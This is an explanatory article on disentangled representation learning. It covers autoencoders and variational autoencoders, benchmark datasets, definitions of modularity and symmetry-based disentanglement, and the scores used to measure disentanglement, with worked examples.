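# Disentangled latent representations: whether an autoencoder can learn one concept per latent dimension

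## What is an autoencoder, and what would a disentangled code look like?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. The list is called the code, and each number in it is a latent, or latent dimension. Because an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, it can learn from unlabelled images. The numbers in the code are usually hard for a person to interpret. Researchers in disentangled representation learning, a branch of machine learning, try to make them easier to interpret, ideally so that each latent represents one concept a person would name, such as an object's colour or position.

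Suppose the data are images of a single disc on a plain grey background, each 64 pixels high and 64 wide. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image takes 12,288 numbers. But the images differ in only two properties, the disc's horizontal position and its colour, which ranges from red through purple to blue. Researchers call the properties that varied when the data were generated "factors of variation", or factors for short. In test data, factors stand in for concepts because their true values are recorded, so researchers can check a code against them.

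The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, maps the 12,288 pixel values to the code, which here needs only two latents. The second half, the decoder, maps the two latents back to 12,288 pixel values. The distance between output and input is the reconstruction error. A common choice is the squared difference, averaged over all $N$ images:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-d(e(x_i))\rVert^2,$$

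where $x_i$ is an image, $e$ the encoder and $d$ the decoder. Training adjusts both halves together, in many small steps, to bring this number down. The narrow middle is essential. If the code were as wide as the image, the network could simply copy its input, and the review *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) accordingly credits the bottleneck with forcing a compact description of the data.

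### Two codes for the same disc

Let $p$ be the disc's position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and let $h$ be its colour, from −1 for red to 1 for blue. One code stores them separately, as $z_1=p$ and $z_2=h$. Another stores their sum and difference, as $z_1=p+h$ and $z_2=p-h$. The sum-and-difference code loses no information, since half the sum of its latents is the position and half their difference is the colour. A decoder can learn that arithmetic, so both codes allow equally good reconstructions.

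The two codes respond differently when a single latent changes. A purple disc in the middle of the image has every latent at 0 in both codes. Raising $z_1$ to 1 in the separate code moves the disc to the right edge and leaves it purple. In the sum-and-difference code, the same change moves the disc halfway to the edge and also turns it halfway to blue. The separate code is disentangled and the sum-and-difference code is entangled. Recolouring the disc, or training a classifier that needs only its colour, takes one latent in the disentangled code and both in the entangled one.

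In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) describe the common intuition that changing a single factor should change a single number in the code. They add that no formal definition is widely accepted yet.

In a latent traversal, a researcher encodes a real image, varies one latent through its range while holding the others fixed, and decodes at each step. The decoded images are printed in a row, with one row for each latent. If the code is disentangled, only one property changes in each row. *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* (Nie, Karras and colleagues, 2020) includes such rows for a robot arm in a kitchen, and in each one the chosen property changes smoothly while the rest of the scene stays the same. The model was a generative adversarial network, in which an image generator learns by competing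 with a second network, and it had labels for 0.5% of the images.

Traversals are easy to understand, and papers still rely on them, but they are weak evidence by themselves. The reader judges them by eye, from a handful of starting images. A traversal also tests only the decoder, or generator, which can be bad even when the encoder is good. When Nie and colleagues removed one term from their generator's training loss, its controllability score on the kitchen images fell from 0.97 to 0.13, out of a maximum of 1, while the encoder's score for separating the factors fell only from 0.81 to 0.72.

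### The variational autoencoder

A traversal is informative only if the decoder produces sensible images from codes that did not occur in training. A plain autoencoder does not guarantee this. Its codes can form clusters with large empty regions between them, and decoding a point from an empty region gives meaningless output (*Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026). *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which discourages such gaps. Most methods for learning disentangled codes build on the VAE.

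Where a plain encoder outputs one number per latent, the encoder of a VAE outputs two, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. They describe a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, over the values that the latent might take for this image. The model then draws a value at random from that curve:

$$z_j=\mu_j+\sigma_j\varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is fresh noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder receives the noisy $z_j$. Writing the draw as a mean plus scaled noise keeps the randomness outside the network, so the training algorithm can still compute how a small change in $\mu_j$ or $\sigma_j$ would affect the result. And because the same image gets a slightly different code on every pass, the decoder has to work across a small region of codes around each mean.

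The model also has a prior, a fixed distribution that the codes should resemble. Kingma and Welling used a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every latent, each independent of the others. The measure of resemblance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over draws from one distribution, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the draw is under that distribution than under another, which is zero only when the two coincide. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the images:

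$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes for the image $x$, $p(x\mid z)$ is the decoder's probability for the image given a code, and $p(z)$ is the prior. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image well from noisy codes. The second term subtracts a penalty when the encoder's distribution differs from the prior.

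This objective is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The evidence is $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the whole model. Computing it requires a sum over every possible code, which is infeasible with a neural decoder. The ELBO never exceeds the evidence, and the gap between them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the encoder's distribution to the exact distribution of codes given the image. Maximising the ELBO therefore improves the model of the data, the encoder's approximation, or both.

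With Gaussians the penalty has a simple form. Each latent contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right).$$

A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds no penalty, but it is useless because it gives the decoder only noise. A latent that encodes the disc's position precisely, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for a particular image, adds a penalty of about 2.3 for that image. A latent stays informative only if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty. Setting the noise to zero and dropping the penalty turns the VAE back into a plain autoencoder.

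After training, researchers usually discard the noise and take the means as the code. Neither term of the ELBO refers to factors or concepts, so any disentanglement in the code is a side effect. Much of the work in the field is an attempt to strengthen that effect by changing the objective.

### From factorial codes to disentangling

Researchers were looking for codes with separate parts before the VAE existed. In 1989 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow and two colleagues studied what are now called factorial codes, which preserve all the information in the input while making the components of the code statistically independent. They suggested minimising the sum of the entropies of the code's individual bits, where entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a variable's value. For a code that loses no information, this sum reaches its lowest possible value exactly when the bits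 are independent. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training networks against each other instead. For each component of the code, a predictor is trained to predict its value from the other components, while the component is trained to be unpredictable.

Mutual information, a related quantity, is how much the entropy of one variable drops on average when the value of another is known. It is zero for independent variables. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues prefer it to correlation for comparing latents with factors in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), because it also captures nonlinear dependence. In the disentangled code for the disc, $z_2$ has positive mutual information with the colour and, if position and colour vary independently, zero mutual information with the position.

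Linear independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as recordings from several microphones that each pick up a different blend of the same voices. It assumes that each recording is a weighted sum of hidden sources, and looks for weights that undo the mixing and make the recovered sources independent. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that this recovers the sources, except for their order and scale, if they are independent and not Gaussian.

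Images are harder, because pixels are seldom weighted sums of the things a person would name. Moving the disc switches some pixels from grey to purple and others from purple to grey. In their review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) saw a similarity between ICA and their own goal, but doubted that a linear map could connect independent factors to complex real-world data. They described an image as the result of interactions between light sources, object shapes and surface materials, so that a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They made disentangling such factors an explicit aim for deep learning.

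It also distinguished disentangling from invariance. An invariant feature ignores some variation, for example in lighting, whereas a disentangled code keeps the lighting and represents it separately. Bengio and colleagues favoured keeping as much information as practical, since one rarely knows in advance what later tasks will need. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses photographs of faces as an example. Recognising expressions doesn't require information about a person's identity, but recognising people does, and a code that keeps expression and identity separate can serve both tasks.

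The review left open what the training objective should be. A year later, in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013), Bengio described the desired code more concretely. A simple transformation of the code, such as a linear one, should be enough to predict each factor, and ideally each prediction should depend on only a few elements, which is a looser requirement than one element per factor. The VAE appeared at the end of 2013, and by the time Kingma and Welling published *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), researchers had used it extensively to search for disentangled factors.

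### The test datasets

Testing whether a code is disentangled requires images whose factors are all known. Five datasets recur in the literature. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released *dSprites*, a set of flat white shapes on black that they described as a unit test. Burgess and Kim (2018) released *3D Shapes Dataset*, a set of rendered solids that most papers call Shapes3D. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) introduced MPI3D, and Nie and colleagues made Falcor3D and Isaac3D.

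| Dataset | Scene | Factors, with the number of values of each | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | a white shape on black | shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | a solid object, with a coloured floor and wall | floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | an object on a robot arm | object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints with 40 each | 1,036,800 in each version |
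| Falcor3D | a living room | lighting intensity 5, three lighting directions with 6 each, three camera coordinates with 6 each | 233,280 |
| Isaac3D | a robot arm holding an object in a kitchen | object shape 3, scale 4 and colour 4, wall colour 4, camera height 4, lighting intensity 4, lighting direction 6, arm movement 8 horizontally and 5 vertically | 737,280 |

MPI3D is the only one of the five datasets with real photographs. Gondal and colleagues built a closed box with three cameras, a turntable for the background and an arm that carried 3D-printed objects. They also rendered the same scenes in a realistic style and a deliberately crude one. They designed the setup so that the arm's position was visible even when the object was symmetrical, because an encoder can't recover a factor that doesn't affect the image. Papers such as *Tripod* (2024) and *L-VAE* (2025) use a smaller MPI3D set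 of 460,800 images.

Gondal and colleagues used crude renderings, realistic renderings and photographs of the same scene to test how far results from rendered images carry over to photographs. They trained 270 models, using six variants of the VAE. Encoders trained on rendered images separated the factors poorly when applied to the photographs. The choice of method and settings transferred better. The configuration that did best on the crude renderings beat a randomly chosen one on real photographs 78% of the time, and the one that did best on the realistic renderings did so 72% of the time. Tests on rendered images are therefore a fair guide to which method to try, but training on them is a poor substitute for training on the real data.

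Falcor3D and Isaac3D were designed to be more realistic, with images up to 1,024 pixels wide. Nie and colleagues shrank the Isaac3D images to 128 pixels for their comparison with VAEs, which had trouble generating larger ones. The collections are still in use. In *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) tested their model on all of them except dSprites.

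Each of these datasets contains exactly one image for every combination of factor values, so the mutual information between any two factors is zero. For example, knowing the colour of the wall doesn't help predict the shape of the object. Ordinary photographs don't cover every combination in this way, and nobody has a full list of their factors.

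## In what sense is disentanglement a form of modularity?

A modular system is one that breaks down into identifiable parts. Sun and Guyon (2023) use this broad definition in *Modularity in Deep Learning* because researchers in different fields add different conditions: that the parts work independently, that each does one job, or that they can be replaced or reused. In a disentangled code, the parts are the latents, and each latent's job is to represent one factor. The network that computes the code may be organised quite differently.

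### Three properties of a code

Researchers have used the word "disentangled" for three separate properties, which two groups set out independently. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) calls them modularity, compactness and explicitness. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) calls them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, respectively. A code is modular if each latent carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if only one latent carries information about each factor, though Ridgeway and Mozer allow a few. It is explicit if a simple model, such as a linear one, can read the factors off the code.

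The disc from the previous section, with its position $p$ and colour $h$ each between −1 and 1, shows how one of these properties can hold without another. In the last row of the table, $p$ and $h$ each take only the values −1 and 1.

| Code | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1=p,\; z_2=h$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $z_1=p+h,\; z_2=p-h$ | no | no | yes |
| $z_1=p,\; z_2=h,\; z_3=-h$ | yes | no | yes |
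| $z_1=p^2,\; z_2=h$ | yes | yes | colour only |
| $z_1=p+2h$ | no | yes | colour only |

The third code stores the colour twice, so it is modular but not compact. The fourth stores the square of the position, which is the same at the left and right edges. Its first latent depends only on position, but no later model can recover which side the disc is on.

The fifth code encodes both factors in one latent. A red disc gets −3 on the left and −1 on the right, and a blue disc gets 1 on the left and 3 on the right. The sign gives the colour, and the exact value gives the position. But left and right alternate along the scale, so no single threshold separates them. Ridgeway and Mozer use a code of this kind to argue that explicitness depends on how much computation it takes to recover a factor, as well as on whether the code contains the information.

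Modularity implies compactness when a code has exactly as many latents as factors and carries every factor. If each of two latents carries at most one factor, and both factors appear somewhere, each factor must have its own latent. The converse is false, because the fifth code would remain compact but not modular if it gained a second latent that carried nothing. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of metrics, links the two properties through the size of the code, since spare latents allow several to carry the same factor and too few latents force factors to share one. Neither property guarantees high explicitness. The same review describes an experiment in which codes scored high on modularity and compactness but had minimal explicitness. Even a latent of pure noise satisfies the definition of modularity, because it carries no factor.

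Ridgeway and Mozer think modularity and explicitness should define disentanglement, but compactness should not. Some factors, such as an object's orientation, fit more naturally into two latents than one. Redundancy also gives training more good solutions to find, whereas a network that must find the smallest possible code can get stuck at a poor solution. *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* (2023) arrived at the same two properties by translating several definitions into one mathematical language. Ridgeway and Mozer concede that compactness makes a code easier to interpret. It is also necessary for a one-to-one match between concepts and latents.

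Training that improves one of these properties can also worsen another. Ridgeway and Mozer trained the β-VAE, a VAE whose objective multiplies the Kullback-Leibler penalty by a constant β, on images of video-game characters. As they raised β, modularity improved but explicitness got worse, a tradeoff that a single "disentanglement" score could hide.

### A definition from symmetry

All three properties require a list of factors, and there is no agreed list outside test datasets. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from the ways the world can change.

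Their example is a grid with one object on it. The object can step horizontally or vertically, and its colour can step around a circle of hues. If it leaves the grid at one edge, it re-enters at the opposite edge. Every step has another that undoes it, and any two steps in succession make a further transformation of the same world. Mathematicians call such a collection of transformations a group. This one splits into three smaller groups:

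$$G=G_x\times G_y\times G_c,$$

for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. The product means that every transformation combines one member of each smaller group, and that members of different groups give the same result in either order.

Let $w$ be a state of the world, and let $f$ be the map from states to codes, which first renders an image and then encodes it. The code is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

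1. Each transformation $g$ has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. The counterpart matches the original, so that $f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)$. Moving the object and then encoding the image gives the same code as encoding the image first and then applying the counterpart.
3. The space of codes divides into subspaces, one for each smaller group, and each group changes its own subspace and leaves the others alone.

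This is modularity stated for subspaces instead of single latents. The definition does not require compactness, because a subspace may have several dimensions. It does not require a linear readout either, although Higgins and colleagues also define a stricter version in which each counterpart is a linear map on its subspace.

The subspaces don't have to line up with the latents either. Moving the disc changes the sum-and-difference code along one slanted direction, and recolouring it changes the code along another. If we ignore the ends of the two ranges, where the disc can't move any further, the code therefore counts as disentangled under the symmetry-based definition, even though both latents mix position with colour. A user who inspects latents one at a time would call it entangled. It lacks axis alignment, the property that each factor lies along a single latent.

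Whether a code counts as disentangled also depends on how we choose to split the object's properties. Suppose that one subspace holds both coordinates of the object's position, mixed together, and another holds its colour. The code is disentangled if we split the properties into position and colour, but not if we also split position into horizontal and vertical. Higgins and colleagues see this as an advantage, since different tasks may need different levels of detail.

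The definition rules out some separations that sound reasonable, such as using a separate latent for an object's rotation about each of three axes. Turning an object by 90° about one axis and then another leaves it in a different orientation from the same turns in the opposite order. The group of rotations in three dimensions is therefore not a product of the three single-axis groups, so no code can give each axis an independent subspace. Rotation as a whole can still be separate from colour.

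Higgins and colleagues assume that the natural division of a group is given, although a group can sometimes be divided in ways that mix colour with position. They suggest that an agent could discover the natural division by acting on the world and observing what stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim that such interaction is necessary.

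They checked the definition against a VAE variant they trained on images of a grid world. The model learned roughly one latent each for horizontal position, vertical position and shade of grey, and moves in the world corresponded to shifts along those latents. The match was approximate because the model did not preserve the wrap-around at the edges. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) considered the group-theoretic requirements too strong in general and proposed a definition that applies to any continuous transformation.

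### Hard and soft modularity

An engineer could separate the disc's position from its colour by giving one encoder only the disc's black-and-white silhouette and another only the average colour of its pixels. Neither encoder could encode the other's factor, however training went. This is hard modularity, in which missing connections keep parts of the architecture separate.

In an ordinary VAE, shared layers compute every latent from all the pixels. The architecture allows $z_1$ to become $p+0.1h$, which is mostly position with a little colour mixed in. Disentanglement is a soft form of modularity in the sense that the factors separate only if training favours that solution, and they may separate only partly.

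Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe the same contrast in terms of a training objective. A hard constraint excludes any model that violates it, while a soft constraint adds a penalty for violations to the objective. The penalty is multiplied by a constant that sets its weight relative to accuracy, so training can produce a model with a small violation if that improves its predictions enough.

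Two other surveys distinguish hard from soft modularity differently, and neither treats a disentangled code as a modular network. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, call explicitly modular architectures "hard". They use "softer" for networks whose modules are connected but must compete for access to information, for example through sparse attention. They discuss disentanglement separately, as a property of a layer's activity. Sun and Guyon call a division soft when its parts overlap. They list disentangled codes among "other notions of modularity", apart from modular data, tasks and architectures.

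Partitioning the architecture does not guarantee separate functions either. Sun and Guyon describe an experiment in which Béna and Goodman built a network from two parallel modules, varied the number of connections between them, and trained it to judge whether two digits had the same parity. The modules specialised only when the connections were extremely sparse. With even a moderate number, their functions became entangled. Hard modularity therefore guarantees separate functions only when the partition is nearly complete or, as in the disc example, when each part lacks the other's input.

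### Separate latents and shared computation

A disentangled code has some of the benefits people expect from modules. For example, one can make a new image by taking the position latent from one disc and the colour latent from another and decoding the pair. Higgins and colleagues even suggest that separate subspaces are in effect separate representations, and that a model could add new ones as it encounters new aspects of the world.

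None of this implies that separate machinery computes the latents. Suppose that the last hidden layer of the disc's encoder has two neurons, with activities

$$a_1=p+h,\qquad a_2=p-h,$$

and that the output layer computes $z_1=(a_1+a_2)/2$ and $z_2=(a_1-a_2)/2$. The code is perfectly disentangled, since $z_1=p$ and $z_2=h$. Yet both latents depend on both neurons. If someone sets $a_1$ to zero, the latents become $(p-h)/2$ and $(h-p)/2$, so one damaged neuron has corrupted position and colour together.

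The decoder also has to combine the factors. To paint the disc, it must put the right colour in the right place, so the value of each pixel depends on both latents. Besserve and colleagues point out that a generator's latents can control interpretable properties even though no particular module of the network is responsible for any one of them. They call disentanglement extrinsic when a change to the image corresponds to a change in one latent, and intrinsic when it corresponds to a change in one group of variables inside the network.

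To look for the intrinsic kind, they generated two images and recorded the activity of one hidden layer for each. They then copied the activity of a chosen group of channels from the second image into the first and ran the remaining layers. If the group is a module, the result should be a plausible image with some features from each original. They found such groups in VAEs and generative adversarial networks trained on images. A VAE's independent prior discourages properties that are correlated in the data, such as skin and hair colour, from occupying separate latents, but this method can also separate those properties.

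Inspecting the latent code therefore cannot replace tests inside the network. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a measure of "circuit modularity" for such tests, separate from the usual disentanglement scores, in a study of six VAE architectures on five datasets.

### Modular subspaces without modular units

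Individual units can also be a misleading guide to how a network is organised. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested for modularity at three levels, each more permissive than the last. Let $r$ be the list of activities of a network's units. They look for a matrix $Q$ that rearranges it into three blocks:

$$Qr=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

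The first block should support task A, the second should support task B, and the third holds everything else. The levels differ in what $Q$ may do:

- **Unit-level modularity:** $Q$ may only reorder the units, so each task must have its own set of units.
- **Orthogonal modularity:** $Q$ may also rotate the space of activities, which preserves lengths and angles.
- **Linear modularity:** $Q$ may be any invertible matrix, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

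These levels are nested, because reordering units is an orthogonal map and every orthogonal map is invertible. For the disc, the code that stores $p$ and $h$ separately is modular at the unit level. The sum-and-difference code needs a rotation, because its factors lie along slanted directions at right angles. A code with $z_1=p$ and $z_2=p+h$ needs a general linear map, because its factor directions meet at 45° and no rotation can change that angle.

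Ablation tests a proposed split by removing one part and measuring the effect. Saha and colleagues trained 256-unit recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry their activity from one step to the next, on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. At every time step, they applied $Q$, set one block to zero, mapped the result back to the units and let the network continue.

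If removing block A harms only task A, and removing block B harms only task B, the result is a double dissociation, which neuroscientists treat as the standard evidence for separate functions in the brain. Saha and colleagues score it as

$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\{0,\; \min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B)\}.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations target, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the collateral drops that each ablation causes on the other task. If the two targeted drops are 0.6 and 0.5 and the collateral drops are 0.1 and 0.05, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The score approaches 1 for a perfect dissociation.

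They compared networks with two activation functions, which turn a unit's total input into its activity. Tanh keeps the activity between −1 and 1, while softplus keeps it positive with no upper limit.

| Activation function | Unit-level | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The softplus network was modular at every level. In the tanh network, ablating sets of units did so much collateral damage that the score was zero, and searching for a better assignment of units raised it only to 0.08. The same network showed a clear dissociation after a rotation. A network can therefore be modular in its subspaces even if its individual units are not specialised. The slightly lower linear score for softplus probably reflects an imperfect search for $Q$, since the best linear map cannot do worse than the best rotation.

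Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough matrix could create a separation that the network doesn't have. They used ten other tanh networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. Only linear maps separated the two judgements, with an average score of about 0.26. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010.

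Tasks that share computation provided a further check. When the second task was the same comparison of stimuli with an added delay or context cue, the best linear score with either activation function was 0.052. This supports the method but limits the main result. The scores of 0.37 and 0.47 come from a pair of tasks chosen because they have nothing in common, so they don't show that the network separates all 11 tasks.

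The motion-and-colour networks also showed that a network need not rely on information that can be read from it. One direction in activity space accounted for 77% of the variance in motion, and another accounted for 76% of the variance in colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The dissociation appeared only when the researchers removed higher-dimensional subspaces. Explicitness tests whether a simple model can read a factor, so it cannot establish how a network uses that factor.

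Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern when separating content from artistic style in image models. Without ablating these models, they checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style more often than its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. In one image model, the ratio between the two rates was 1.1 when $Q$ could only reorder units, 7.2 for a rotation and 16.1 for a general linear map. In language models, rotations and linear maps likewise separated syntax from meaning much better than reordering did. These retrieval tests are weaker evidence than the ablations, because they show how the information is arranged but not what happens when it is removed.

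None of these networks was an autoencoder trained to disentangle, and the recurrent networks were tested for whether they separated tasks, whereas disentanglement concerns separating factors. But the same geometry applies to an autoencoder's code, where single latents can be poorly modular even if the factors separate cleanly along slanted directions. In practice, slanted directions are harder to find. Saha and colleagues had to fit $Q$ using the correct answers to each task for the recurrent networks, and 640,000 stylised images with known content and style for the image models. With an axis-aligned code, a user can find the factors by varying one latent at a time.

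## How is disentanglement measured?

Judging latent traversals by eye is too slow for comparing hundreds or thousands of codes, so researchers use numerical scores, most of which run from 0 to 1. Nearly all of these scores require labels, which can be the true factor values for thousands of images or a program that renders an image for any chosen factor values. Researchers encode images with known factors and check how the latents relate to those factors, so unlike traversals, the scores test the encoder and not the decoder.

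Some scores compare images that share the value of one factor. Others start from a table with a row for each factor and a column for each latent, where each entry measures how closely that factor and latent are related.

### Scores that hold a factor fixed

The BetaVAE score, which came with the β-VAE in 2017, relies on a simple expectation. If a latent carries only the disc's colour, two discs of the same colour should have the same value of that latent, wherever they are in the image. Locatello and colleagues computed the score as follows:

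1. Pick a factor at random, give it a random value, and draw 64 pairs of images that share this value and vary at random in every other factor.
2. Encode the images and take the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair, latent by latent.
3. Average the 64 differences. The result is a list with one number per latent, and its label is the factor that the images shared.
4. Make 10,000 such lists and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the list.
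5. Report the classifier's accuracy on 5,000 new lists.

Because the classifier can combine latents, a code can get a perfect score without having a latent for every factor. Suppose the discs also vary in size, and the code has one latent for position, one for colour and none for size. The difference in the position latent is zero when the images share a position, and the difference in the colour latent is zero when they share a colour. When the images share a size, neither difference is zero, so the classifier can predict "size" and the code scores 1, although it contains no information about size.

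Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, proposed the FactorVAE score to remove this kind of failure. It uses batches of images that share the value of one factor. For each latent, the researcher divides the variance within the batch by the variance over the whole dataset. The latent with the smallest ratio is recorded with the shared factor. After many batches, each latent is matched to the factor it was recorded with most often. The score is the share of new batches in which this matching correctly predicts the shared factor. In the example with the missing size latent, the position or colour latent has the smallest ratio when the images share a size, so about a third of the predictions are wrong.

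Settings vary between papers. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used batches of 200 images and 800 votes, whereas Locatello and colleagues used batches of 64 images and 10,000 votes. Guessing among five factors would be right a fifth of the time, so the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores both have a baseline above zero.

The Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), from 2019, measures how well a latent stays the same when factors other than the one it encodes change. To compute it for the disc's colour latent, one averages the latent over all red discs, then over the red discs at each position, and records the largest distance between the overall average and the average at any position. One repeats this for every colour, averages the results, divides by the largest shift when colour may vary too, and subtracts the quotient from 1. A score of 1 means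 that moving the disc never shifts the colour latent. Because the score uses the largest shift, a large shift at a single position can lower it.

### Scores from a table of factors and latents

The most common way to fill the table is with mutual information. Let $v_i$ be factor $i$ and $z_j$ latent $j$. Dividing their mutual information by the entropy of the factor gives the normalised mutual information,

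$$N_{ij}=\frac{I(v_i;z_j)}{H(v_i)},$$

which is 0 if the latent carries nothing about the factor and 1 if it determines the factor completely. Latents are usually continuous, so researchers often sort their values into bins (Locatello and colleagues used 20) and count how often each bin occurs with each factor value.

The Mutual Information Gap (MIG) compares the two largest entries in each row. With $K$ factors,

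$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(N_i^{\text{largest}}-N_i^{\text{second}}\right).$$

MIG measures compactness. It is high when, for each factor, one latent carries much more information about that factor than any other. It doesn't compare how much information a single latent carries about different factors, so it can't detect a latent that carries two. With an empty second latent added, the code $z_1=p+2h$ from the previous section, where position and colour each take two values, gets the maximum MIG of 1.

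The Separated Attribute Predictability score (SAP) computes the same gap from a different table, in which each entry is the accuracy of a simple linear model that predicts a factor from one latent alone.

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score works down the columns. For latent $j$, let $i^*$ be the factor with which it shares the most information. The latent's score is

$$M_j=1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq i^*}I(v_i;z_j)^2}{(K-1)\,I(v_{i^*};z_j)^2},$$

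and the code's score is the average over latents.

In 2023 Hsu and colleagues introduced InfoMEC, a set of three scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness. With $L$ latents, the modularity score is

$$\mathrm{InfoM}=\frac{\dfrac{1}{L}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{\max_i N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}}-\dfrac{1}{K}}{1-\dfrac{1}{K}},$$

and the compactness score applies the same idea to rows:

$$\mathrm{InfoC}=\frac{\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\max_j N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}}-\dfrac{1}{L}}{1-\dfrac{1}{L}}.$$

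The inner fraction in InfoM is the largest entry's share of its column's total. That share can't fall below $1/K$, so the rest of the formula rescales it to start at 0. Hsu and colleagues preferred a share to a gap because a gap ignores every entry except the top two. Before computing either score, they remove latents that barely vary. The explicitness score, InfoE, uses a linear model that predicts each factor from all the latents. It is the proportion by which this model's prediction loss is lower than that of a model given no latents, averaged over the factors.

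Eastwood and Williams's framework, known as DCI, also has three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts by training a model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict each factor from all the latents. The table entry $R_{ij}$ is the importance of latent $j$ in predicting factor $i$, for example how much the trees' splits on that latent improve the prediction. Dividing each column by its sum gives proportions $p_{ij}$, and the disentanglement score is

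$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{L}\rho_j\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_{ij}\log_K p_{ij}\right),\qquad \rho_j=\frac{\sum_i R_{ij}}{\sum_{i,l}R_{il}}.$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a latent that matters for only one factor and 0 for a latent that matters equally for all of them. The weight $\rho_j$ is the latent's share of the total importance, so latents that the model hardly uses have little effect on the score. Completeness is the same calculation applied to the rows, and informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

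| Score | Table entries | Calculation | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | mutual information | gap between the top two entries in each row | compactness |
| SAP | accuracy of prediction from one latent | gap between the top two entries in each row | compactness |
| Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity | mutual information | squares of the smaller entries in each column, relative to the largest | modularity |
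| DCI disentanglement | importance in a trained model | entropy of each column | modularity |
| DCI completeness | importance in a trained model | entropy of each row | compactness |
| InfoM | normalised mutual information | largest entry's share of each column | modularity |
| InfoC | normalised mutual information | largest entry's share of each row | compactness |

### A worked example

Suppose a code for the disc has three latents with the following normalised mutual information:

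| | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Colour | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

For InfoM, the largest entry's share is 1 in the first column, 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 in the second and 1 in the third. The average is about 0.958, and rescaling gives (0.958 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.92. For InfoC, the largest entry's share is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533, in the position row and 1 in the colour row. The average is about 0.767, and rescaling gives (0.767 − 0.333)/0.667, or about 0.65. For MIG, the gaps are 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for position and 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 for colour, which average 0.45.

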